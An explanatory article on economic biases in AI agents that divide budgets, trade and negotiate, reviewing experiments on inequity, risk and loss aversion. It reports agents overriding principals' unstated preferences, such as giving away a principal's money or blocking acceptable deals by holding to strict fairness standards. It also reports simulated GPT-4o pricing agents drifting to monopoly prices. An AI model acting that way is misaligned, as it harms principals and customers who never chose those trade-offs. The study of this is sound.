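# Economic biases in AI agents that allocate resources, and why they matter for safety

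## What an economic bias in an AI agent is, and how it causes harm

An AI agent makes decisions and acts on them, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Most agents today run on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write and reason in words, and have tools such as a payment account or a database. Some now divide budgets, place trades and bargain over prices. This work involves trade-offs, such as between a larger total and fairer shares, or between money now and more money later. An economic bias is a systematic difference between the trade-offs an agent makes and those that its principal (the person or organization it decides for) or the rules of the job call for. Bias here does not mean prejudice against a group of people, though a single decision can involve both.

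In a made-up case, a foundation gives an agent $100,000 to divide between two job-training programmes and tells it to use the money well. The programme in the northern town gets one person into work for every $2,000, and the one in the southern town for every $5,000. If the agent sends all the money north, 50 people find work. If it splits the money equally, 35 people find work (25 in the north and 10 in the south). The agent splits the money equally that year and the next, although nobody asked it to.

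### Four leans

An equal split of that sort is a sign of inequity aversion, which is a willingness to give up some of the total, or some of one's own share, to make the shares more equal. When the agent is a party to the deal, it can offer the other party more than it needs to, and it can turn down a poor offer even when the alternative is nothing. Economists call the first tendency guilt and the second envy, without implying that the agent has feelings.

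Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with a higher average payoff. An agent that takes a certain $400 over a coin toss for $1,000 or nothing gives up $100 on average. Loss aversion, which is easy to confuse with risk aversion, is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. A loss-averse agent refuses a coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100. Its choices also depend on the starting point, so it might leave a weak programme out of a new budget but refuse to cut the same programme from an old one.

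Time discounting means valuing a payoff less the later it comes. Some discounting is justified, since money in hand earns interest. It becomes a problem when the agent's discount rate differs from the principal's. An agent that discounts more steeply than its principal might, for example, pick a six-week course that fills vacancies this spring over an apprenticeship that would place twice as many people in three years.

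An agent can have an economic bias without wanting anything. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, states that language models are not sentient and have no wants. But training on human text, and then on human feedback, leaves them with tendencies that work much like preferences. Developers instil some of these on purpose, such as caution and politeness, while others come from the text without anyone choosing them.

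### Biased against what?

Whether the 15 missing jobs are a fault depends on the reference standard, which is the preference we use to judge the agent. There are four possible standards, and in the foundation's case they can all differ. Suppose the director, if asked, would want $30,000 to go to the south because unemployment is worse there. The foundation's deed guarantees each town at least a fifth of the money. In a survey, ordinary people split the money 60 to 40 on average.

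| Reference standard | Split it calls for (north / south) | People who find work |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's own preference | $70,000 / $30,000 | 41 |
| The legal or professional rule | at least $20,000 each, so at most $80,000 / $20,000 | up to 44 |
| Average human behaviour | $60,000 / $40,000 | 38 |
| Payoff maximisation | $100,000 / $0 | 50 |

An agent that sends everything north fully meets the last standard, maximisation, but breaks the deed. One that copies the survey looks human but departs from what the director wants. An agent that acts on someone's behalf should surely treat the rule as a limit and follow the principal's own preference within it. What people choose on average may not be what this principal wants, and maximisation is right only where the principal wants the maximum.

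Research mostly uses the other two standards because they are readily available. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) compares language models with human subjects from classic experiments and with *homo economicus*, the textbook agent who cares only about his own payoff. It also notes that how strong a tendency should be depends on the user. For example, someone saving for retirement may need more risk aversion than others. *Examining LLMs in Economic Settings* (Ross, 2024), an MIT thesis on the same work, uses the term "economic alignment" for the question of which human preferences we would like a model's decisions to reflect.

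So a difference from the human average is not necessarily a fault. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, put nearly three times as much weight as humans did on not coming out ahead of the other party. A foundation that wants equal shares might be content with that, but a firm that uses the model to negotiate would not be. Chen and colleagues expect different domains to need different profiles, with pricing agents held to competitive prices, for instance, and benefit agents to equal treatment of all claimants.

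### Reading a preference off choices

Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their choices, reasoning that consistent choices reveal the trade-off behind them. Ross and colleagues applied this method to nine models from 2023 and early 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 2.1, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. None of these models is near the current frontier, so the study now matters more for its design than for its findings about particular models.

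In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum to a responder, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Each model played both roles. In the gambling game, the model compared a gamble with seven sure amounts and accepted or rejected each one. In the waiting game, it chose between some amount up to $1,000 immediately and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers asked each question 100 times. They used the acceptance rates to find a switching point, such as the smallest offer that the model accepted more than half the time. They then fitted a utility function, a formula that assigns a value to each outcome, to the pattern of choices. This produced a few numbers that measure, for example, how much the model gives up for equality or how fast a payoff loses value with delay.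 Researchers can use those numbers to predict choices that the experiment didn't include.

All of this assumes that the model understood the question, so each game had a competence test. In the ultimatum game, a model had to calculate correctly what each side would receive. In the gambling game, it had to avoid contradicting itself, for example by rejecting one sure amount and then accepting a worse one. In the waiting game, it had to value money less the longer the delay, and to prefer some money to none. Six of the nine models passed the test for the ultimatum game, two for the gambling game and three for the waiting game. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed all three.

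Four models, including Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, failed the test by sometimes choosing $0 now over a positive sum later. Without the test, a discount rate fitted to such answers would make a model look extremely impatient, when in fact it had not understood the choice. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, though. Ross and colleagues concede that a model could pass and still misunderstand the game, or could be repeating answers from published experiments in its training data. Their method also assumes that models would act as they say they would.

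The fitted parameters are estimates and deserve some caution even where the model is competent. In a May 2024 thesis, Ross found the models generally more averse to losses than people and less averse to risk. In a paper with Kim and Lo later that year, Ross found them less averse to losses than people and about as averse to risk. Even the direction of the gap between models and people can therefore change between two versions of one research project.

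### From a hidden weight to a harm

We can measure inequity aversion as the number of jobs an agent would give up to avoid a split of $100,000 to nothing. Suppose a second foundation has the same two programmes, but its agent can only send everything north or split the money equally. The equal split results in 15 fewer jobs. The agent therefore splits the money equally if it would give up more than 15 jobs to avoid the unequal split, and sends everything north if it would give up fewer. The number at which the decision changes, here 15, is called the switching value.

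Suppose the foundation would give up at most 5 jobs to split the money equally. An agent that would give up 10 is twice as averse to inequality but does no harm, because both would send the money north. An agent that would give up 16 splits the money equally, and 15 fewer people find work. The foundation values the equal split at 5 jobs, so it counts this mistake as a net loss of 10. Had it been willing to give up 14, the same mistake would have been a net loss of 1. A slight bias changes only close decisions, where each mistake does little harm, so it causes serious damage only when repeated, while a strong bias can cause serious damage in one decision.

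Copies of an AI agent tend to repeat the same bias. If 300 foundations employ 300 grant officers, the officers' biases differ and some of their errors offset each other, but if the foundations all rent copies of one agent, the errors are mostly in the same direction. The Agentic Systems Lab, a research group that runs behavioural experiments on language models, worries that agents will systematically misjudge preferences or probabilities and that these errors will grow as systems interact.

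The error is also hard to see, because the payments go through, the accounts balance, and an equal split looks decent. Only someone who knows what the northern programme could have done with the money will notice the 15 missing jobs. Reading the developer's published principles would not help much either. Chen and colleagues point out that a text listing fairness and helpfulness does not show how the finished system weighs them against payoffs when they conflict.

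For many uses, an economic bias is a performance problem rather than a safety problem, even if every step of the argument above is right. The agent doesn't deceive anyone or escape human control. It allocates resources badly, and the buyer should get a better one. If an assistant suggests an equal split and the director overrules it, for example, the director loses only a minute.

The comparison with a spreadsheet fails when the agent acts alone. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) makes the general point that less human oversight leaves agents more room to misread what a user intends. A wrong trade-off is one such misreading, and an agent can make it even when it understands every word of the task. Better models do not obviously fix this. Cook and colleagues tested newer models than Ross and colleagues had, and found a stronger aversion to unequal shares.

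Ordinary performance tests are also designed in a way that misses economic biases, because they look at one model's answer to one user. Chen and colleagues write that a model may be "harmless in a chat window and dangerous as a repeated price ...". In their simulation, two GPT-4o agents set prices as rivals, under an instruction not to undermine profits. Prices drifted to the monopoly level and at times above it, although the agents never communicated. In a real market, a cooperative tendency that makes an assistant pleasant would have cost money to customers who had no say in choosing the agent. Chen and colleagues also cite the flash crash of 2010, which arose from automated systems interacting at speed and which no trading algorithm's designer intended. No language model's tendency to favor equal shares has yet caused harm on that scale. But safety work in other industries mostly concerns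 severe harm that nobody intended and nobody is in a position to stop.

### What makes a use sensitive

The same lean can be trivial in one job and serious in another. Six features of the job make most of the difference.

1. Closeness to the switching value. If the agent's estimated preference sits near the point where the decision flips, a small lean, or a small error in measuring it, settles the outcome.
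2. Irreversibility. The foundation can correct next year's grant. It cannot recover a house sold at the wrong price, or give back a place on a course that has already run.
3. Length of horizon. A payoff of $1,000 one year away is worth $971 today at a discount rate of 3% and $926 at 8%, which hardly matters. Thirty years away it is worth about $412 or about $99.
4. Repetition by the same model. Many decisions by copies of one model add up in one direction.
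5. Counterparties who can exploit the lean. A supplier who learns that a purchasing agent likes to meet in the middle will open with an absurd price. The two training programmes have no such move, unless they learn to inflate their figures.
6. Absence of a human check. A person who approves a finished decision counts as a check only if they can see the alternative that the agent passed over. A plausible equal split will otherwise sail through.

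### How far agents already take such decisions

So far, AI agents have worked mostly under supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about a million tool calls, which are single actions by agents that customers had built on the company's Claude models. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and no other field, including finance, reached more than a few percent. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. But those averages mainly describe coding, they come from one provider, Claude classified the calls, and the data end in early 2026. One cluster consisted of agents trading cryptocurrency for profit with very little human direction, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

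In July 2026, British retail finance firms similarly kept humans in the loop in most cases and had begun to pilot systems with more freedom, according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), written for the Financial Conduct Authority. Mills describes a spectrum of human roles, from operator, who uses AI as a tool, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, who watches while the AI acts within agreed limits. The law firm Freshfields (2026), in its summary of the review, places most deployments to date at the operator and collaborator end, and says that how far they move will depend partly on the risk of the activity and how easily decisions can be reversed. Mills also warns that relying on similar models could make firms behave alike.

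Retail trading has moved faster. On 29 September, the American brokerage Robinhood (2026) announced an agent inside its app that can build strategies and trade for a customer around the clock. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for outside agents since May. The new agents will be open to millions of users, who choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*), so a few models could end up managing a large number of portfolios.

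The public is less interested than the product launches suggest. In the surveys behind PYMNTS's *The Money Prompt*, 16% of American respondents in July to September 2026 were interested in letting AI manage their money directly, down from 20% in September to November 2025. Mills reports that one in five British adults is open to AI making decisions for them. People who do give an agent access to their money may have to pay for losses caused by its bias. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) reports that Wells Fargo and Citi, two large American banks, hold customers responsible for the mistakes of any agent they let into their accounts.

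## Testing for inequity aversion, and what it does to a division

Most tests of inequity aversion in language models use a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. It covers two parties who divide some money. If the party that decides gets x and the other party gets y, the decider values the outcome at

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The envy parameter α is the amount the decider subtracts for every dollar it is behind, and the guilt parameter β is the amount it subtracts for every dollar it is ahead. If both are zero, the decider cares only about its own money. An AI agent has no money of its own, so when it acts for a principal, x is what the principal gets, and an agent with a high guilt parameter gives away the principal's money.

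*Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pools 85 estimates of these parameters in people, drawn from 26 articles. The averages are 0.426 for envy and 0.290 for guilt, though the estimates vary a lot across individuals and studies.

### A threshold at one half

Suppose two firms share a stand at a trade fair, and the organizer later refunds $10,000 to one of them. The contract doesn't cover refunds, so that firm's AI agent has to decide how much to pass on. If the agent keeps everything, its firm is $10,000 ahead, and the outcome is worth 10,000 − 10,000β to the agent, where β is its guilt parameter. If it passes on half, neither firm is ahead, and the outcome is worth 5,000. An agent with a β of 0.49 therefore keeps the whole refund, which it values at 5,100, while an agent with a β of 0.51 values keeping it all at only 4,900 and gives away $5,000.

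The agent's best choice is either to give nothing or to give until the shares are equal. Each dollar it passes on costs its firm $1 and narrows the gap by $2, which changes the value of the outcome by 2β − 1, where β is the agent's guilt parameter. If that number is negative, giving any money makes the outcome worse. If it is positive, each dollar improves the outcome until the shares are equal, after which giving more would put the agent's own firm behind. A small difference in β can therefore have a large effect. An agent with a β of 0.55 costs its firm $5,000 more than one with a β of 0.45.

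The switching value is 0.5 only when the other party receives a full dollar for each dollar the agent gives up. If the other party receives r dollars instead, the switching value is 1/(1 + r). For example, if the second firm can claim matching funds and receives $3 for every $1, the switching value falls to 0.25. If fees take 75 cents of every dollar, it rises to 0.8. An agent with a guilt parameter of 0.3 would therefore keep an ordinary refund but share one that qualifies for these matching funds.

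### The ultimatum game mixes fairness with caution

In the ultimatum game, a rejection leaves both sides with nothing. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder with envy parameter α accepts only offers of at least α/(1 + 2α) of the pot. That is 23% for a responder with average human envy and a third for one with an α of 1. A proposer who can't tell which of these responders it faces might sensibly offer 40% even if it cares only about money, and a proposer who cares about fairness might make the same offer.

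The dictator game removes the responder's power to punish the proposer by rejecting the offer. Many proposers still give something, even though they could keep the whole pot.

Ross and colleagues used only the ultimatum game, on models from 2023 and early 2024. On average, GPT-4 offered 46% of the pot, GPT-4 Turbo offered 47%, and Claude 2.1 and Gemini 1.0 Pro offered about half. Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo offered more than they kept, at 56% and 62%. The pots ranged from $2 to $10, and offers had to be in whole dollars. A proposer who always offered half, rounded down to the dollar, would average about 46% across those pots, so GPT-4 may have been splitting them as evenly as whole dollars allowed. As responders, the models generally accepted lower offers than people do, except for Llama 2 13B, which rejected every offer.

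Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) got a similar result from Gemma-7B, a small Google model, in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*. The model offered 46% to 48% on average and accepted almost any positive offer.

Both papers conclude that models have more guilt and less envy than people, but the evidence on guilt is weak. Ross and colleagues calculate the guilt parameter as 1 minus the share that the model offers, and the figures in Corazzini and colleagues fit the same calculation. A more generous model therefore gets a lower guilt parameter. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave away more than GPT-4, but its parameter is 0.38 and GPT-4's is 0.54. The calculation would suit a choice between keeping the whole pot and an option that gives both players the same smaller sum. When it is applied to ultimatum offers, any model that splits the pot about equally gets a guilt parameter of about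 0.5, whatever its reason for the split.

### Dictator offers in the Federal Reserve paper

Cook and colleagues chose the dictator game because it removes fear of rejection. In their version, the responder can refuse an offer, but the proposer then keeps the whole pot and so loses nothing. They tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and left out closed ones such as GPT-4 and Claude.

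Eight of the models also played a pie game as a check, in which the proposer cuts the pot in two and the responder picks a piece. Even a selfish proposer should cut the pot in half, and all eight models came close to doing so. The check is weak, though, because a model that answers "half" to any question about sharing would also pass.

In the dictator game, most models offered close to half when the prompt told them to act as the proposer. (Several offered far less when they only advised the proposer.) The table gives Cook and colleagues' regression estimates of those offers, next to the parameters they fitted to each model's choices. It follows Fehr and Schmidt in using α for envy and β for guilt, which the paper reverses, and converts the paper's natural logarithms back to ordinary values.

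| Model | Offer as proposer | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 54% | 3.68 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 2.59 | 2.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 51% | 2.32 | 1.75 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 47% | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 49% | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 44% | 1.63 | 1.72 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 44% | 1.53 | 2.09 |
| Phi 4 | 45% | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 0.17 | 3.30 |
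| Gemma 3 | 0% | no estimate | no estimate |
| People (average) | | 0.29 | 0.43 |

Gemma 3 has no estimates because it always offered nothing, which leaves no variation to fit. Llama 4 Maverick also offered almost nothing, although its average rose to about 20% when the prompt addressed it directly as a player. The smaller Llama 4 Scout offered close to half in both versions of the prompt. A buyer therefore can't assume two models from one family will divide money the same way.

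The bottom row of the table differs from the paper's human comparison because that comparison contains a mistake. Cook and colleagues cite Nunnari and Pozzi for human values of −0.86 for α and −0.71 for β, which convert to 0.42 and 0.49. In the paper's notation, 0.42 should be people's guilt, but it is their envy. The 0.49 matches neither the average for envy nor the average for guilt. A later version of the meta-analysis, Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022), doesn't explain the 0.49 either. It draws on 289 estimates and gives 0.467 for envy and 0.331 for guilt. The mistake weakens the paper's case by making the gap between the models' guilt and people's guilt look smaller than it is.

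The sizes of the model estimates are much less certain than the table suggests. A guilt parameter above 1 implies that a proposer who is ahead would rather burn a dollar than keep it, and Cook and colleagues did not test whether any model would do that. The fitting method also estimates three unknowns, which are guilt, envy and the amount of noise in a model's answers. Under this formula, a set of dictator offers contains only two relevant facts, which are how quickly offers become rarer as they fall below half and as they rise above it. Phi 4's estimates are 1.48 for guilt, 1.82 for envy and 0.31 for noise, but values of about 0.80, 0.21 and 0.10 would predict practically the same offers.

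The offers do show whether a model's guilt parameter is above or below 0.5. It is above 0.5 for eight of the ten models, and below 0.5 for Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and the human average. So most of these models would pass on half of the trade-fair refund, while an agent with the average person's parameters would keep all of it. This difference matters far more to the firm than whether the guilt parameter is 0.8 or 1.5.

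### When people and models judge the same shares

Houses and heirlooms are harder to divide equally than money. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) studied such goods in *Fair Like Us?*, using two standards from the theory of fair division. A share is proportional if its recipient values it at an equal fraction of the whole or more, which for four people means at least a quarter. An allocation is envy-free if nobody values another person's share above their own. Envy-freeness is stricter, because a share worth at least as much as every other share must also be worth at least the average.

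In the test, four pirates divide ten pieces of treasure. In one question, a pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and gets a trophy and a jacket, which are worth $73 to him. His share is proportional because it is worth more to him than a quarter of the total, $59. If another pirate has the diamond, the stone bust and the radio, which the first pirate values at $101, the allocation is not envy-free. It may still meet a looser standard, envy-freeness up to one item, which allows envy if removing one item from the other pirate's share would end it. Without the diamond, that share is worth $63 to the first pirate, less than his own.

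The human answers came from an earlier experiment, in which 150 people each judged ten such allocations from one pirate's point of view. Han and colleagues paired each person with a run of each model, which answered the same ten questions in the same order with the same information. The models ranged from Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, to GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model from 2026.

Models gave the same answer as their human partner between 55% (DeepSeek-R1) and 67% (Phi-4) of the time, with GPT-5.6-Terra at 61%. Random guessing would match about half the answers to a yes-or-no question, so these rates are unimpressive. But people also disagree with one another, so no single answer can match all of them. Phi-4 matched the most common human answer to each question 82% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Terra did so 68% of the time. Models that reason at length did no better than smaller ones.

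Much of the disagreement came from the models' stricter standards. People judged their share acceptable in 73% of cases, compared with 30% for GPT-5.6-Terra. Most models, especially those that reason at length, rated envy-free allocations fair more often than people did, and all other allocations fair less often. When a share met only one of the looser standards, people accepted it about half the time, while the models with the most advanced reasoning almost never did.

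This seems to conflict with the ultimatum game, in which models took low offers that people would refuse. Part of the reason may be that the two tests used different models. The stakes also differ, because a responder who rejects an ultimatum offer loses the offer, whereas a model that calls its treasure unacceptable loses nothing. A model's strict opinion about fairness may therefore be weak evidence of what it would give up for fairness.

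If an agent acts on its strict opinion, the people it represents can end up worse off. When two heirs inherit one house, for example, no assignment of the house alone is envy-free. Han and colleagues point out that a model that insists on a stronger guarantee could block an agreement that its principal would have accepted and that would have left everyone better off.

The study also let some participants swap their treasure with another pirate, after telling them how much each of the others valued the two shares. When a swap would leave both pirates at least as well off, people made it less than half the time, while every model made it more than 80% of the time. A substantial fraction of people also made swaps that helped the other pirate at their own expense, but most models never did. Some of those people may have swapped by mistake rather than out of kindness, since people also missed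 many swaps that would have helped them. Still, it is odd that most models never gave anything up here, given how generous the proposers were in the dictator game.

The human participants were mostly from the United States and Canada, and the pirates did not differ in need or merit. Both facts limit how far the results apply to a job such as rationing medical care.

### Dividing work among other people

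The foundation's agent splits a budget between two towns and gets no share itself, so neither guilt nor envy in Fehr and Schmidt's sense applies to it. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of decision on 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025.

Each model worked for a company with four workers. In each of 30 rounds, it received four tasks of different sizes and gave one to each worker. Pay depended only on the size of the task, while the company's revenue also depended on the worker's productivity. Per unit of work, the other three workers earned the company 7, 13 and 19 times as much as the least productive one.

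Suppose a round has tasks of 10, 20, 30 and 40 units. If the most productive worker gets the largest task, the next most productive the second largest, and so on, the company earns 1,300. If the workers rotate through the tasks so that each does the same amount over time, they all get the same pay and the company earns 1,000 per round on average. In the experiment, equal pay cost the company about 30% of its maximum revenue.

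The instructions included two conflicting goals, maximizing revenue and minimizing differences in total pay, but didn't specify how much weight to give each. Fish and colleagues ran every model on the same 18 sets of tasks and scored each result from 0 (the most equal allocation) to 1 (the most profitable). They also measured each model's reliability, defined as 1 minus the standard deviation of its 18 scores.

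| Model | Efficiency score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| o4-mini | 0.07 | 0.94 |
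| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Fifteen of the 16 models favored equality over revenue, several almost completely. Incompetence doesn't explain this, because in a separate test Fish and colleagues gave the models only one goal, either revenue or equal pay, and every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.92 out of 1.

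A model's average score doesn't show how much its runs vary. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 0.19 overall, but each of its runs came out either below 0.4 or above 0.8. A company that gave it the same instructions in two offices might get equal pay in one and large pay gaps in the other. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku also tended towards extremes, while Claude 4.5 Opus, a later model, was almost perfectly consistent.

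No score on this test is wrong, because the company asked for both goals and never ranked them. One possible reason most models lean toward equality is that equal pay can be fully achieved, at a difference of zero, while revenue can always be a little higher. A model might therefore meet the equality goal first and then earn what it can. Fish and colleagues treat the scores mainly as a way to rank models, and do not conclude from Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score of 0.69 that it prefers efficiency in every setting. But a company that doesn't specify how much each goal matters will probably get close to equal pay from most of these models, and may lose nearly a third of its revenue without having decided to.

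The ranking seems to carry over to at least one other area, perceived political slant. Fish and colleagues compared it with a survey in which Americans rated the slant of language models' answers. Developers whose models preferred equality in the work test also tended to have models that respondents saw as leaning further towards the Democratic Party. The comparison covers only four developers, so it is suggestive at best.

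### Care, imitation or a habit of looking fair

An equal split can come from inequity aversion rather than kindness. Collins, in *Distribution*, shows the difference by rewriting Fehr and Schmidt's formula so that the penalty for inequality becomes a weight on the other party's payoff. When the decider is ahead, the weight is β, so the decider wants the other party to have more. When the decider is behind, the weight is −α, so the decider wants the other party to have less. A decider who cares about the other party would put a positive weight on their payoff in both positions.

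Suppose an agent's side has $40 and the other side has $60, and the agent can give up $5 so that the other side gains $30. An agent that only dislikes inequality refuses, because the gap would grow from $20 to $55. An agent that cares enough about the other side accepts. Both agents might give money in the dictator game, where the proposer starts ahead, so the game can't distinguish them. The pirates' swaps come closest to a proper test, and most models never accepted a loss for another's benefit in those swaps.

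The models' explanations suggest that they were partly repeating their training data. In the experiments by Cook and colleagues, Phi 4 justified offering 40% by saying that offers of 40% to 50% "are commonly accepted". That is useful to know in an ultimatum game, but in Phi 4's game a refusal would have given it the whole pot. Gemma 3 explained its tiny offers as a bet that the other player would take something over nothing. This is the textbook solution to the ultimatum game, so Gemma 3's selfishness, like Phi 4's generosity, may have come from its training data. When Cook and colleagues disguised the dictator game as a currency trade, offers generally moved towards zero, apparently in part because the models no longer drew on the literature about such games.

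But a model's explanation doesn't always accurately describe how it reached its answer, and imitation alone doesn't explain why many more models repeat the generous human result than the selfish textbook one. Training on human feedback probably contributes, since people tend to reward answers that seem fair and considerate. In one of Cook and colleagues' prompts, the person who receives the money is also the user, so a generous offer pleases the user directly. Phi 4 also wrote that low offers could "provoke negative feelings". A habit of giving answers that look fair would also fit the equal pay in the work test, where the model had nothing to gain or lose, and the lack of sacrifice among the pirates, since a pirate who keeps his own treasure doesn't look unfair.

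The evidence therefore counts against the idea that agents split equally because they care about others, but none of these studies separates imitation from a trained habit of looking fair, and a buyer would want to know which it is. If an agent is imitating textbook games, it should split equally less often when its job doesn't resemble one, and laboratory tests will exaggerate the problem. If training has taught it to look fair, equal splits should be most common when the agent is talking to the people who benefit from them, as in a negotiation.

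## Testing for risk and loss aversion, and what they do to a choice

The text that language models learn from is full of people avoiding gambles, so an agent might pick up caution in the same way as a taste for equal shares. Most researchers measure caution with prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. Its value function turns an amount of money x into a subjective value, counting gains and losses from a starting point such as the current budget:

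v(x) = x^a for a gain

v(x) = −λ · (−x)^b for a loss

The number λ is loss aversion. If λ is 2 and the exponents are equal, losing a given sum counts twice as much as winning it. If a is below 1, each extra dollar of gain adds less value than the one before, which makes a gamble worth less than its average payoff. If b is below 1, each extra dollar of loss also counts for less, which makes a gamble more attractive than a sure loss. (Papers usually write these exponents as α and β, but they have nothing to do with envy and guilt.)

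The theory also has a weighting function, which turns a probability p into the weight that the decider gives it:

w(p) = p^φ / (p^φ + (1 − p)^φ)^(1/φ)

If φ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If φ is 0.6, a 1% chance counts as about 6% and a 99% chance as about 91%. The value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's value times its weight.

Researchers estimate these numbers from choices by finding certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that the decider finds as good as the gambles. For a coin toss that pays $1,000 or nothing, the certainty equivalent is $500 for an agent that cares only about the average payoff. With a at 0.88, the usual estimate for people, it is $455. If the agent also distorts probabilities with a φ of 0.6, the certainty equivalent falls to $369. If this agent could have $400 for certain instead, it would therefore choose the coin toss without the distortion and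 the $400 with it.

### One bet and a hundred bets

Suppose an agent can take an even bet that wins $150 or loses $100. If we leave out the exponents and the weighting, the agent values the bet at 0.5 · 150 − 0.5 · λ · 100, or 75 − 50λ, so it refuses when λ is above 1.5. (With both exponents at 0.88, it refuses when λ is above 1.43.) Refusing the bet costs $25 on average.

If the agent is offered 100 such bets, each on a separate coin, and judges them one at a time, a λ of 2 makes it refuse them all, giving up $2,500 on average. Taking all 100 would lose money overall only if the agent won fewer than 40, which happens about 2% of the time. An agent that judged the bets as a package would refuse it only if its λ were above 200. But many agents handle each request in a fresh session, so they never see the bets together.

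The 2% figure holds only if the bets are independent. If all 100 depend on the same coin, for example because 100 copies of one agent back the same forecast, there is a 50% chance of losing $10,000. The average gain is still $2,500, but many principals would want the agent to refuse. An agent with a λ of 2 refuses in both cases, which is a costly mistake when the bets are independent but may be right when they all depend on the same coin.

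### How loss-averse are people?

Tversky and Kahneman put λ at 2.25 in 1992, and Corazzini and colleagues still use that figure as their human benchmark. Newer estimates are lower, but they vary. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) cites three meta-analyses, which give 1.96 (from 150 studies), 1.31 (from 17 studies) and 1.07.

The lowest figure comes from a re-analysis of the data behind the highest, and applies only to lotteries with gains and losses of equal size and no ordering. Experimental design may matter because people who mostly see large gains and small losses could come to regard a $100 loss as large. Yechiam co-wrote the re-analysis, so he is a party to the dispute.

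A person with a λ of 1.96 refuses the $150 bet, and one with a λ of 1.31 accepts it. A model with a λ of 1.2 is much less loss-averse than people by the highest of the three estimates, but slightly more loss-averse by the lowest. Any claim that models are less loss-averse than people therefore depends on which human study is used for comparison. A buyer can avoid this problem by asking the principal which bets to accept.

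### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

In 2024, Ross and colleagues fitted these formulas to GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, the only models that passed their test for the gambling game. Neither model distorted the probabilities of gains, and both were less risk-averse about gains than people, although the paper's summary describes models' risk aversion as similar to people's. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a gamble to a sure loss, as people tend to, while GPT-4 preferred the sure loss. GPT-4 Turbo also sometimes made riskier choices than its stated strategy called for.

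Corazzini and colleagues estimated a λ of 1.54 for Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a λ of 0.80 when the prompt gave the model a man's or a woman's name. They took the first figure to mean that Qwen needs a gain about 1.5 times the loss to break even, which implies that it would refuse the $150 bet. But their estimates also include exponents of 1.06 for gains and 0.93 for losses, which make a large gain count for much more than an equal loss. With all the estimates included, the formula predicts that Qwen would accept the bet, even if the possible loss were $190. Comparing λ across studies can therefore mislead, and it is safer to compare the choices that each fit predicts.

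In the most recent test, from June 2026, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) gave nine models a choice between a sure amount and a 50/50 gamble, with stakes between £0.20 and £12. Five of them (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 nano) accepted at least 94% of the gambles that were better on average than the sure amount and at most 10% of those that were worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 84% of the better gambles and 11% of the worse ones. Llama 4 Maverick accepted 32% of the better gambles and 23% of the worse ones, so its choices seem to have depended little on which option was better on average. Estimates of loss aversion (λ) ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across the nine models.

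When the gamble and the sure amount had the same average, every model except GPT-4o mini usually chose the sure amount. This is the mildest form of risk aversion, and it costs nothing on average. Most of the newer models would probably accept the $150 bet, at least at small stakes. It is less clear whether they would follow the averages with £12 million.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how good or bad each outcome would feel, without suggesting that the models feel anything. When a prompt covered a single outcome, eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. When two of the models rated all the outcomes together, their ratings became almost proportional to the money. Neither pattern reliably helped explain the models' choices. To learn what an agent will do with a risky budget, a tester should therefore have it make choices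 rather than ask it how a loss would feel.

### Fifty models and five tasks

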